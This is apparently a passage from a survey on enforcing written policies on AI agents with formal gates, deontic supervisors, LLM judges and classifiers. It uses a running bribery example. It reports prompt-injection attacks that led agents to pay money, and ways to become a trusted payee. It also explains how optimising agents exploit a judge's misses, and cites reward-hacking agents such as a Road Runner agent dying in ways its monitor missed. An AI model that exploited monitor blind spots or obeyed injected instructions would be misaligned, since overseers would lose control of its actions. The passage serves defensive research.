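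A milder version of this problem occurred in the experiments. In 8 of the 288 attacks, the agent followed the hidden instructions by sending money to a known payee, and the gate let the payment through. With a different model as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks. In one case the user had only asked a question, and the agent sent a known payee $40,000 in four instalments. Yu and colleagues suggest requiring a specific request for each payment, but they haven't tested this. The requirement would stop the building firm's agent from paying the consultant on its own initiative, but a manager could still ask the agent to pay the consultant's invoice, whether or not the manager knew what it was for.

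The transaction history may not be reliable either. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker might become a "known" payee by first sending the account a small sum.

How much the rule lowers the agent's success rate depends on the task. In the banking tasks without attacks, the rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, which could be chance. In a set of workplace-messaging tasks, similar rules cut it from 90.5% to 14.3%, because much of the work involved links and channels that the agent had found by reading. A purchasing agent that looks for its own suppliers would have the same problem, since the gate would block payments to any new supplier the agent found.

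### A proof about the rules, and a judge for the policy

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write their rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The rules can refer to the past. For example, the agent may change an order only if it has looked the order up before. The gate allows a call exactly when

- at least one rule permits it,
- it meets every requirement that applies,
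- no rule forbids it, and
- the gate can evaluate all these rules without an error, such as a missing fact.

Sankar and colleagues prove that the gate's program follows the rules' formal meaning for every possible history. They assume that the gate receives accurate facts and that every tool call with consequences passes through it. The proof doesn't cover the translation of written policies into formal rules. For τ²-bench, a language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The rules include only the parts of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

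In tests with five language models, agents without the gate executed at least 33 calls that the formal rules forbid. With the gate they executed none, as the design guarantees. To measure compliance with the full written policy, Sankar and colleagues had a language model check each conversation for violations. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 5.6% with it. When the gate also reported which rule the agent had broken, the figure was 6.5%.

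It is tempting to read the 5.6% as the part of the policy that the formal rules leave out. But Sankar and colleagues sorted the 85 calls behind that figure by the judge's objection, and many had nothing to do with missing rules:

| Why the judge flagged the call | Calls | Do the formal rules cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't accept that the customer had confirmed | 33 | yes |
| It couldn't see a fact that the gate had used, such as the customer being abroad | 15 | yes |
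| The agent transferred the customer to a person | 12 | no |
| The agent lacked consent for something that needs no confirmation under the formal rules | 11 | no |
| The agent handled the customer's requests in the wrong order | 9 | no |
| Other reasons | 3 | no |
| The call only read data | 2 | – |

The judge was probably wrong about the 15 calls where it lacked a fact. The 33 disputes over confirmation are less clear. The judge read only the conversation, while the gate relied on records from a simulated confirmation screen. Another language model produced those records, and an audit of similar conversations found that some were wrong, so the judge may sometimes have been right. The written policy doesn't regulate the order in which the agent handles requests, so the nine calls flagged for order broke no rule. That leaves at most 26 flagged calls that might have broken a clause missing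 from the formal rules.

The true number of violations could still be higher, because the judge may have missed some, and Sankar and colleagues don't report how often it does. The judge was also one of the five models being tested. With the gate in place, it flagged 1.8% of its own conversations, the lowest rate of the five. It may have committed the fewest violations or missed more of its own than of the other models'. The fall from 9.7% to 5.6% is more informative than either figure alone, as long as the judge's errors were about equally common with and without the gate.

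If the building firm's formal rules left out its written ban on bribery, the count of forbidden calls would stay at zero no matter how many bribes the agent paid. A judge reading the messages might still notice some of the bribes.

A gate on tool calls also has little control over what the agent writes. In another benchmark, attacks that aimed only to make the agent say something harmful succeeded 41.0% of the time without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it. This is a serious limitation for a firm worried about bribery, because offering a bribe can be a crime before any money is paid. A gate could restrict who receives the agent's messages, but to block an offer it would need some way to recognise one in the text.

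LeanGuard can also look for a small change to a blocked call, together with a proof that the rules allow the changed call. For example, it can reduce a purchase to fit the remaining budget. In a test on recorded conversations, it found such a change for 88 of the 252 blocked calls where the problem was an amount, a payment method or a similar detail. The danger is the same as with projection, because under a $100 gift limit LeanGuard might turn a $5,000 bribe into a $100 one. Sankar and colleagues allow only changes that preserve the user's intent, but the user may intend to bribe or coerce someone.

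### Three other ways to translate a policy

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, first circulated as PCAS. FORGE records which messages and tool results may have influenced each of the agent's actions. A rule can then block an email to an outsider if it depends on both a secret file and an untrusted document, even though either alone would be acceptable. The building firm could use this to hold any payment that depends on a message from the permit office. That rule would catch a payment the agent made after reading an officer's promise, but it would also hold the official application fee and would miss a deal made over dinner.

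A language model can translate a policy into FORGE's rules, but Palumbo and colleagues say this step has no formal guarantee. They recommend checking that every relevant requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy.

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a short program to enforce the policy, along with a contract that specifies what the program must do. A verifier then proves that the program meets the contract. The user still has to check that the contract matches the policy, because the language model wrote the contract too.

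When the agent acts, another language model reads what it is doing and fills in the program's inputs. Suppose the firm's program has an input called "is_bribe" and blocks the payment whenever it is true. The verifier could easily prove that this program never allows a payment marked as a bribe. But the language model would decide which payments to mark, and the proof does not show whether it marks them correctly.

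In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate policies into Cedar, a language for access rules. A program checks the rules for errors and contradictions, and a language model compares them with the original text. They used an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records, for which other researchers had written 23 rules by hand. The automatic translation covers more of the policy than the handwritten rules do, but Mondl and colleagues don't give an exact share. They left out clauses that would need a classifier, such as a ban on helping anyone to re-identify patients.

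One of the clauses they kept lets the agent use patient data only for patient care. In Cedar, this became a check that a field called "purpose" contains the words "patient care". The agent fills in that field itself, so it would pass the check by writing "patient care" whatever it wanted the data for, much as the building firm's bribe passes as "consultancy, site works". The check therefore tests the agent's stated purpose, while the clause restricts its actual purpose. A check of this kind can still be useful, because it makes the agent state a purpose that an auditor can later compare with what it did.

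Wider coverage doesn't necessarily make a better gate. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through their rules, including runs on ordinary tasks where the 23 handwritten rules were already in force. Cedar would have blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to add something to a patient's record. Many of the blocks came from rules that require the agent to confirm details with the user first, which the policy also requires. Mondl and colleagues didn't test whether an agent could still do its job under these rules.

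The five systems verify quite different things:

| System | What its makers verify | How much of the policy the rules cover |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Each rule can function with the available tools | Candidate rules from 6 of 8 airline sections and 8 of 12 retail sections |
| LeanGuard | The gate follows the formal meaning of its rules | The parts that a check on tool calls can enforce |
| FORGE | Every requirement has a rule and every rule has a basis in the policy, though without proof | No figure |
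| VeriGuard | The program meets its contract | No figure |
| Cedar translation | The rules contain no errors or contradictions; a language model compares their meaning with the policy | More than 23 of 88 rules |

None of these checks proves that the rules mean the same as the written policy. Such a proof would need a formal statement of what the policy means, which is what the translation was supposed to produce.

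### Exceptions, conflicts and broken duties

Written policies also contain exceptions, conflicting duties, and instructions for what to do after someone has broken a rule. The gates above handle conflicts simply. In LeanGuard and FORGE, a ban always overrides a permission. If two rules for a tool contradict each other, NOMOS removes both from that tool.

*Deontic logic*, the logic of duties and permissions, offers more structure. In it, O(x) means "x is obligatory", and x is forbidden if O(not x) holds and permitted otherwise. *Defeasible* versions of the logic add rules that apply only if no stronger rule defeats them, so a policy can have exceptions without contradicting itself.

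A *normative supervisor* uses such a logic to work out an agent's duties before each action. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes one built for an agent that plays a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which it isn't supposed to eat ghosts. Like a shield, the supervisor removes forbidden actions from the agent's options. If every action would break some rule, it picks the least bad one.

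The consultant's threat to wreck the building firm's machinery creates a conflict of this kind. Suppose the firm adopts four rules:

- **R1.** If someone demands money with a threat, the agent must not pay.
- **R2.** If the firm's machinery is in danger, the agent must protect it.
- **R3.** If a person is in danger, the agent may pay.
- **R4.** If the agent has paid when it was forbidden to, it must tell the manager the same day.

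The firm ranks R3 above R1, and R1 above R2. If paying is the only way to protect the machinery, the supervisor reaches these conclusions:

| Situation | How the rules apply | The agent's duty |
|---|---|---|
| The consultant threatens a crane | R1 forbids paying and R2 requires it; R1 ranks higher | refuse |
| He threatens the crane and its driver | R3 defeats R1, so nothing opposes R2 | pay |
| He threatens only the crane, and the agent pays anyway | The agent has broken R1, so R4 applies | tell the manager |

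The second result may surprise the firm. R3 only permits payment, but once R3 defeats R1, the duty to protect the machinery makes payment obligatory. To leave the choice to its manager, the firm would need another rule.

R4 is a *contrary-to-duty* obligation, which arises only when the agent has broken another duty. Ordinary temporal logic handles these badly. Suppose the firm combines R1 and R4, for a case where paying is always forbidden, in the formula

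G(¬pay) ∧ G(pay → X report).

The first part requires that the agent never pay, and the second that it report any payment at the next step. If the agent never pays, the second part is automatically true, so it adds nothing to the rule. Once the agent pays, the whole formula is false whether or not the agent reports the payment. A shield built from this formula would treat reported and unreported payments as the same failure, while the supervisor can record that the agent has broken R1 and still require the report.

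Priorities can also settle conflicts between laws. A firm subject to both American and British law could rank the British ban on small payments to speed up paperwork above the American exception for them, and the supervisor would then forbid the payments. If only American law applied, the supervisor would need information about whether the clerk had any discretion, which a ranking of the rules can't provide.

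Supervisors can also use definitions, such as "a payment to a registered relative of an official counts as a payment to the official". But a definition of "bribe" would have the open texture that Hart described, so it would be unclear whether it covered some cases.

In Pac-Man, the game state shows whether the agent has eaten a ghost, but the rules about the consultant can be applied only after someone has classified his message as a threat. Likewise, the firm could add a top-ranked rule against bribes, but the supervisor would still allow the $5,000 payment for the permit until someone labeled it a bribe.

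## Classifiers and language-model judges in place of the predicate

The normative supervisor would forbid the building firm's permit payment as soon as someone labelled it a bribe. A program could supply that label by reading the record and estimating whether the payment is forbidden. The program could be a classifier trained on labelled examples or a *judge*, meaning a language model that reads the written rule and gives a verdict. The firm could also keep a formal rule and have a model score the terms that are hard to define, such as "promise".

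Any of these programs will make mistakes. The *miss rate* is the share of forbidden acts that a program lets through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of permitted acts that it flags. Researchers often report *recall*, which is one minus the miss rate, and *precision*, which is the share of flagged acts that are forbidden.

### Classifiers and learned costs

To train a classifier, the firm would collect records of past payments, have people label each one as a bribe or not, and adjust a model until its scores separate the two groups. It would then choose a cutoff and forbid every payment that scores above it.

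*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises an earlier cost model for language models, which was trained on pairs of answers labelled by which of the two was more harmful. That model could give a harmless answer a positive cost just because it was slightly worse than another harmless answer. It also reacted more to alarming words than to the purpose of a text. The paper proposes labelling each answer as harmful or harmless instead. The firm would need labels of this kind too, but its classifier might still rely on words. It will learn to recognise careless emails, for example, if most of the bribes in the firm's files were discovered through them.

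Researchers first derived costs from written rules in simple games. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, built a grid world with lava, water and grass, where an agent collects objects while obeying a sentence such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." One neural network takes the sentence and the agent's surroundings as input and predicts which cells to avoid and how many times the agent may enter them. A second network uses these predictions to choose moves. People wrote 984 sentences for the grid world, and the final tests used sentences the agent hadn't seen in training.

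*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the first network with two general-purpose language models. One shortens the rule, and the other converts the rule and a description of the agent's situation into two lists of numbers. If the lists are similar enough, the agent incurs a cost of 1. In one version of the grid world, these predicted costs had a precision of 89.8% and a recall of 98.0%. Agents trained on them sometimes broke the rules less often than agents trained on the true costs, perhaps because false alarms made them more cautious.

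This works in a game because the program that describes the situation can detect the lava and include it in the description. The building firm logs its bribe as "consultancy, site works", which isn't close in meaning to "do not bribe". A legitimate payment for an anti-bribery course might match the rule more closely.

A language model can also write the cost function as code. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) prompts one to write a function that returns 1 for unsafe observations and, to be conservative, for some near misses. This function is again a formal predicate and has the same limits.

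### Judges that read the rule

A judge doesn't need labelled payments. Google Cloud offers one for companies' agents under the name "semantic governance policies". An administrator writes a rule in plain English, for example that the agent mustn't process refunds above $75 automatically. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, a language model reads the rule, the user's request, the chat history, the list of tools and the proposed call. It returns either ALLOW or DENY with an explanation.

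By default, the model also checks whether the call matches what the user asked for, and the call must pass both checks. The second check helps against instructions an outsider has hidden in an email. It does less against bribery, because a manager who writes "get the permit by Friday, whatever it takes" may well be asking for a bribe. Google Cloud presents the judge as a supplement to access controls and rate limits.

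Language-model judges are more useful for rules that depend on a conversation than for rules such as a $75 limit, which hardly need one. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) shows this with simulated airline tasks from τ²-bench. Its judge reads the whole conversation, the written policy and a checklist that a language model has drawn up from the policy. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either allows the agent's tool call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing.

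They tested three agents, each with a judge built on the same model as the agent, and ran every task four times. In 24 of the 50 tasks, the agent was supposed to refuse a request. The judges brought all three agents to a correct result on all 24 in every run, while the agents alone managed this on 75% to 96% of them. The table shows the share of all 50 tasks that each agent completed correctly in all four runs, and compares the judge with guards written in ordinary code, which see only the proposed call:

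| Agent | No guard | Code guards | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The code guards made two of the agents worse because they blocked too many legitimate changes.

When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from the judge's input, no legitimate change got through in 104 runs, because the judge could no longer tell whether the customer had agreed. Like a predicate, a judge cannot distinguish cases with identical records, and much of this judge's advantage comes from its longer record. Consent is also easy to look for, because the agent asks for it and the customer replies in the same conversation, whereas people who arrange a bribe usually avoid leaving such a reply.

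### Formal rules with scored terms

The firm could write a rule such as "a payment is a bribe if the payee is an official's relative and has promised a decision in return". It could check the first condition against a register of relatives and use a model only to estimate the probability of the second from the messages. If the consultant is on the register and the model estimates a 0.8 probability of a promise, the payment is permitted with probability 0.2.

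In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) developed a shield that uses such probabilities. In their example, a network processes a camera image and outputs a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle ahead of a car. The rule assigns a probability of 0.9 to a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

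The shield doesn't block an action outright. It multiplies the probability that the policy gives each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to one:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s),

where P_π(safe | s) = Σ_a P(safe | s, a) π(a | s) is the average safety of the original policy. Suppose the firm's agent has three options:

| Action | Original probability | Probability that it is permitted | New probability |
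|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the consultant for the permit | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Pay for a soil survey | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Wait | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The average safety of the original policy is 0.50, and reweighting raises it to 0.77. Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never lowers this average. If p is the safety of a randomly chosen action, the new average is E[p²]/E[p], which is at least E[p] because a variance can't be negative.

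However, the agent still makes the suspect payment 24% of the time. If it had originally chosen that payment with probability 0.99 and waited otherwise, the figure would be 95%, and an agent that always chose the payment would still always make it. The proof also assumes that the scores are correct. If the model scored the bribe 0.95 because its invoice looked routine, and scored a payment to an honest but unfamiliar supplier 0.6, the shield would push the agent towards the bribe.

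The formula suits training because it is differentiable and lets the agent learn from the scores of actions it didn't take. Across three games, with sensors that were more than 99% accurate, agents trained this way broke the rules 51.3% less than agents without a shield and 24.5% less than agents whose shield rounded every sensor reading to yes or no. Most of these tests used a one-step lookahead. A three-step lookahead reduced violations further, but a fourth step made the calculation 45 times larger, and each evaluation took 27 seconds.

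Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this problem by training a second model to estimate whether a whole course of action will be safe. It predicts the expected product of the scores for the individual steps. In their navigation tests, they assumed correct rules and noiseless sensors. If a fallible model supplied the scores, many scores slightly below 1 could multiply to a low one. Thirty honest steps that each score 0.98 have a product of about 0.55, so a single bribe that scores 0.99 would look much safer.

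*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applies scored terms to agents that use websites. A language model extracts rules from policy documents, writes them in temporal logic, and rewrites vague terms until a program can mark each one true or false. When the agent acts, models and other tools assign these values, and a program checks the rules, weighting some rules more heavily than others.

ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the rules that agents had broken, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full policy and asked for a verdict, it identified 31.5% of the broken rules, with a false-alarm rate of about 7%. Asking it about each rule separately helped it find more broken rules but raised the false-alarm rate to between 15% and 18%. When ShieldAgent supervised a live web agent, the share of completed shopping tasks that followed the policy rose from 46.8%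 to 65.3%, so about a third still broke the policy.

Rewriting vague terms makes rules easier to check, but it can change them. For example, "the payment is a bribe" might become "the payee is on the register of relatives". A program can check the second condition, but it is a different rule.

### What becomes of the guarantee

With correct labels and a correct model, a shield that allows no risk keeps every policy out of forbidden states. A fallible classifier or judge can offer only an average. Let F be the expected number of forbidden acts that the agent proposes, and m the miss rate. If every act has to pass the check and blocked acts don't happen, then

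expected violations = F × m.

The miss rate isn't a fixed property of the judge, because it depends on which forbidden acts the agent proposes. If a share w_k of them are of kind k, and the judge misses a fraction m_k of that kind, then

m = Σ_k w_k m_k.

Suppose a judge misses 10% of bribes that are offered bluntly and 60% of those that are only hinted at. If an agent proposes 100 bribes and half are hints, the judge lets 35 through. If 90 are hints, it lets 55 through. A miss rate measured on one agent's proposals may therefore be wrong for another agent, or for the same agent after more training, which can reinforce the proposals that get past the judge.

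An average error rate also can't guarantee that a bribe never gets through. If the miss rate is 26% and errors are independent, an agent that proposes ten bribes has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

A shield that plans ahead also needs labels for situations that haven't happened yet. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. A language-model judge can't label messages that haven't been written, so someone would have to simulate them.

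If the labels on future states are wrong, the shield will make mistakes earlier. Suppose the consultant offers the firm a contract with a "success fee", which he will collect by direct debit once the permit arrives. If the classifier labels this debit as an ordinary payment, the shield lets the agent sign. If a message the following week clearly shows that the fee is a bribe, the classifier may correct its label, but the agent can no longer stop the payment.

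False alarms spread backwards too, because the shield blocks an action if even one possible response leads to a state it must avoid. Suppose an honest contract could lead to any of 50 states, and the classifier wrongly flags each with a probability of 1%. If these errors are independent, the chance that the shield blocks the contract is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Misses are less likely to spread when several forbidden states could follow, since the shield lets the agent sign only if the classifier misses all of them. But those states will often look alike, so a classifier that misses one may well miss the rest.

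### A judge of corruption

There is little direct evidence on how well judges recognise bribery. In the closest study, *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had language-model agents play the institutions of simulated governments, such as ministries, courts and central banks. A separate model then checked 28,112 transcript segments for corruption.

The judge's rubric has 14 categories. It defines bribery as an "exchange of value for favorable decisions or rule-breaking" and extortion, which it groups with coercion, as obtaining something of value through threats, intimidation or abuse of authority. The judge scores each segment from 0 to 5 on four dimensions and takes a weighted average. Under the standard setting, a segment counts only if the judge detects corruption, the average is at least 3.0, and the judge's stated confidence is at least 70 out of 100.

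The weights have an odd consequence for small bribes. In this example, the firm's permit payment and a $40 bottle of wine that openly buys a favourable inspection receive plausible scores:

| Dimension | Weight | Permit payment | Bottle of wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of entrusted power | 0.30 | 5 | 5 |
| Link to a private benefit | 0.25 | 5 | 5 |
| Concealment | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| Scale and harm to institutions | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
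| Weighted average | | 3.95 | 2.75 |

The wine gets full marks on the two dimensions that make it a bribe, but it can't reach 3.0 because the bribe is small and nobody hid it. A more sensitive setting, with cutoffs of 2.0 and 50, could count it. The rubric's emphasis on scale makes sense for studying governments, but a firm that wants to forbid every bribe would need different weights.

To check the judge's yes-or-no verdicts, the researchers drew 200 segments at random and had at least three people label each one without seeing the verdict. The raw agreement between annotators was 82%. Some of that would happen by chance, so the study also reports Fleiss's kappa, which is

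κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and here it was 0.61. Measured against the majority label, the judge had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.74. In other words, it missed about a quarter of the segments that most annotators considered corrupt. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru say that such scores should support decisions and not enforce rules by themselves.

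People agree more when the question is narrower. Ling and colleagues had two annotators check 92 decisions from EconSafeBench, their set of tests for agents in financial roles, and the annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.91. The judge agreed with their consensus on 89.1% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.66. It did worst on euphemisms, where it agreed on 77.1% of 35 decisions and tended to miss violations. These figures imply that euphemisms accounted for about eight of its ten disagreements with the consensus. Such a judge may therefore miss a bribe that is described indirectly, as when a firm's consultant says that his brother "looks after people".

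### Ten bribes in 100,000 payments

Suppose a large company makes 100,000 payments a year, of which 10 are bribes. It uses a judge with a recall of 0.74, as in the corruption study, and an assumed false-alarm rate of 1%. On average:

| | Bribes | Honest payments |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7.4 | 1,000 |
| Passed | 2.6 | 98,990 |

The judge catches about seven bribes, misses three and flags 1,000 honest payments. Only 0.7% of the flagged payments are bribes, compared with a precision of 82% in the simulated governments. Precision is lower mainly because corruption is much rarer in the company's accounts than it was in the simulations.

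The assumed false-alarm rate of 1% may also be too low. An observed agreement of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.61 imply a chance agreement of about 0.54, which happens if annotators answered "corrupt" about 36% or 64% of the time. If 36% of segments were corrupt, a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.82 imply that the judge flagged about 9% of the clean ones. If 64% were corrupt, it flagged about 29%. Routine invoices are probably easier to clear than the speeches of simulated ministers, so neither rate applies directly to the company's payments. But at 9%, the company's judge would flag 9,000 honest payments.

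Half of the flagged payments would be bribes only if the false-alarm rate were about 1 in 13,500. With 1,000 false alarms a year, a company that blocks every flagged payment holds up more than 100 honest ones for each bribe it stops. If a person reviews the flagged payments instead, at ten minutes each, the false alarms take about 170 hours a year.

Using the judge's verdicts as costs in a constrained MDP would be worse, because more than 99% of the measured cost would come from honest payments. An agent could reduce its cost most easily by avoiding honest suppliers that the judge tends to flag.

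The company could improve these odds by using a formal predicate first. Suppose 500 of the payments, including 8 of the 10 bribes, go to people with a recorded link to an official. If the judge examines only these 500, it catches about six bribes and flags about five honest payments. The other two bribes never reach the judge, so the company pays about four bribes instead of about three.

### The same rule in different words

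Unlike a predicate, which gives the same answer every time, a judge may change its verdict when the question is reworded. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested this in *JudgeSense* with 25 judges and 880 items. They asked each judge about an item in two wordings, and repeated each wording to measure how often the judge disagreed with itself when the wording stayed the same. They then subtracted that rate from the rate of disagreement between wordings.

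Rewording reduced agreement by 5.7 percentage points on yes-or-no questions about whether a statement was true, and by 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. None of the tasks involved rule-breaking, but the difference is a reason to be wary of rubrics that depend on scores from 0 to 5. A consistent judge can also be inaccurate, because giving the same wrong answer under both wordings counts as agreement.

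Judges of agents' conduct can be just as sensitive. In one case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms of service. A Claude Haiku model judged this unsafe when the policy used "must not" and safe when it used "is prohibited from". In another case, GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on a slightly deceptive marketing email when a lenient policy replaced a strict one. That change was reasonable because the two policies had different requirements.

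The wording of a question can also change how models interpret legal text. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 disputes about insurance contracts, such as whether a satellite navigation system is a car "accessory". They asked each question in nine ways, some of which differed only in whether "yes" or "no" came first. Slight changes in format could produce very different conclusions, and the models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 people who judged the same disputes. The most capable model tested was GPT-4, so newer ones may do better, though JudgeSense found effects of wording in much more recent models.

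The firm could word its question in several ways or ask several judges, and compare the answers. This would catch some unstable verdicts. Adding judges would help less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much independent information as two.

### What a judge's accuracy measures

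The best argument for judges is that they can use context no rule mentions. A judge might connect the consultant's remark about his brother, the officer's surname and a payment made two days before the permit arrived. A programmer could write a rule for that combination only after thinking of it, and the next bribe will involve different details. PolicyGuard's results show that a guard that reads such context can prevent violations and block fewer legitimate actions.

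The main argument against classifiers and language-model judges is that their accuracy figures only cover corruption that is visible in the transcripts. A recall of 0.74 means that the judge flagged 74% of the segments that annotators considered corrupt, and the annotators worked from the same transcripts. If a deal had left no trace in a transcript, both would have called the segment clean, and that would have counted as a correct answer. This matters less in a simulation, where the agents act by writing text. Outside a simulation, the two brothers can settle the permit over dinner, so a judge with the same recall on transcripts would probably miss a larger share of real bribes.

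Agreement with annotators is still useful. Juries also decide bribery cases by weighing evidence, and a language-model judge that agrees with annotators who have read the full record carefully will catch bribes that can't be identified from a payment log. Agreement figures are much less informative when the annotators disagree about the rule itself.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how 26 language models and three examiners graded answers to Thai bar-exam questions. The examiners and models agreed where the grading rules were explicit. Where the rules left interpretation open, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and the models overwhelmingly adopted the majority's. A judge selected for its agreement with a panel of people will therefore tend to apply the majority reading, and its consistency will hide the disagreement among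 experts.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a related point about Kevin Newsom, an American judge who asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". His question assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. We make the same assumptions when we ask a model whether the firm's $5,000 thank-you is a bribe, although the justices in *Snyder* split six to three over whether the statute covered such rewards.

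The firm can handle this part of the problem by writing one reading into the judge's instructions, for example that a reward to an official counts as a bribe even if nobody agreed to it beforehand. Annotators who apply the same instruction should disagree less, and the judge's error rate will be easier to interpret. But the judge would still have to detect that the consultant gave the $5,000 to the official who had approved the firm's site, when the invoice lists only "consultancy, site works".

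## What optimisation does to a fallible classifier

Suppose the building firm tests a bribery classifier on old payments and finds that it misses one bribe in ten. That figure holds for payments like the ones in the test. But the purchasing agent looks for the most profitable deal that the classifier will approve, and bribes are often more profitable than honest deals.

### The most profitable approved deal

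Suppose the agent can choose among 1,000 deals, and the 20 most profitable involve bribes. The classifier misses each corrupt deal with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and never flags an honest one. On average, it approves 980 honest deals and 2 corrupt ones, so it classifies 998 of the 1,000 correctly. A deal picked at random from those it approves is corrupt only about 0.2% of the time.

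The agent signs the most profitable deal the classifier approves. Every corrupt deal is more profitable than every honest one, so the agent signs an honest deal only if the classifier catches all 20 bribes. The probability of that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the agent signs a corrupt deal about 88% of the time.

The agent can exploit the classifier's mistakes without intending to deceive anyone. It may have no concept of bribery and simply sort a list by profit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about language models, where an optimiser can exploit a scorer's mistakes without understanding them, just by keeping the outputs with high scores.

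More generally, if k corrupt deals are more profitable than the best honest one, and the classifier misses each with probability m, the agent's choice is corrupt with probability

1 − (1 − m)^k,

again assuming independent misses and no false alarms. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance that the best approved deal is corrupt |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| The classifier misses 26% of bribes, like the corruption judge in the simulated governments | 99.8% |
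| It misses 1% | 18% |
| It misses 0.1% | 2% |
| Only 5 of the 20 corrupt deals beat the best honest one | 41% |
| Profit is unrelated to corruption | 0.2% |
| The classifier misses either all 20 bribes or none | 10% |

The effect disappears when bribes pay no better than honest deals, because choosing by profit then doesn't favour them. Wahi gives a similar case, in which a scorer overrates every output by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly. The effect is also smaller when there are fewer deals to choose from. With 50 deals, one of them corrupt, the figure is 10%.

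The last row is less reassuring than it looks. If a classifier misses all 20 bribes because they go through relatives, it will probably miss next month's bribes too, and the agent will sign a corrupt deal every month.

Selection also matters when honest success is rare. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, studied language models that attempt a maths problem repeatedly until an automatic checker accepts an answer. Suppose a share α of the attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of these and a share m of the wrong ones. Then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

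(1 − α)m / (α + (1 − α)m).

If a classifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, 9% of the answers it accepts are wrong when half the attempts are correct, and 66% are wrong when only one in 20 is. Human experts found this pattern when they reviewed a random sample of accepted answers. The share that were wrong was 28% where the model had needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. By the same logic, if there is almost no honest way to get a permit by Friday, a plan to get one by then that passes the classifier is quite likely to be corrupt.

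### Game-playing agents

An early video game experiment had the same elements as the example. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn three Atari games for about four and a half hours and block any action that would cause a "catastrophe". They then trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions, and the network took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours.

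The catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, and shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. The classifier prevented every catastrophe in both games. In Pong it also worked on agents it hadn't been trained with, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. An agent could raise its score by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. Deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the agent found a way of dying that the classifier didn't recognise, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. A test during the first few million frames would have missed the problem.

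Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) later turned to moral judgments in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, labelling the immoral actions in the source code of 25 text adventures. Even in walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. The researchers had a language model trained on everyday moral judgments rate how immoral each action an agent considered was. If the rating passed a threshold, they subtracted enough from the action's estimated value that the agent would almost never choose it.

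This lowered the average immorality score per game by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its tables. When the true labels replaced the model's ratings, the score fell to 0.13, so nearly all the remaining immorality came from the model's mistakes. The experiment doesn't show how many of those mistakes were ordinary misses and how many were over-represented because the missed actions earned reward.

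MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, extends this approach to 134 text games with labels for deception, theft, killing and other harms. According to the summary in *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained on reward alone achieved the most goals and behaved the least ethically. Pan and colleagues also trained agents with an "artificial conscience", a model that penalises harmful actions.

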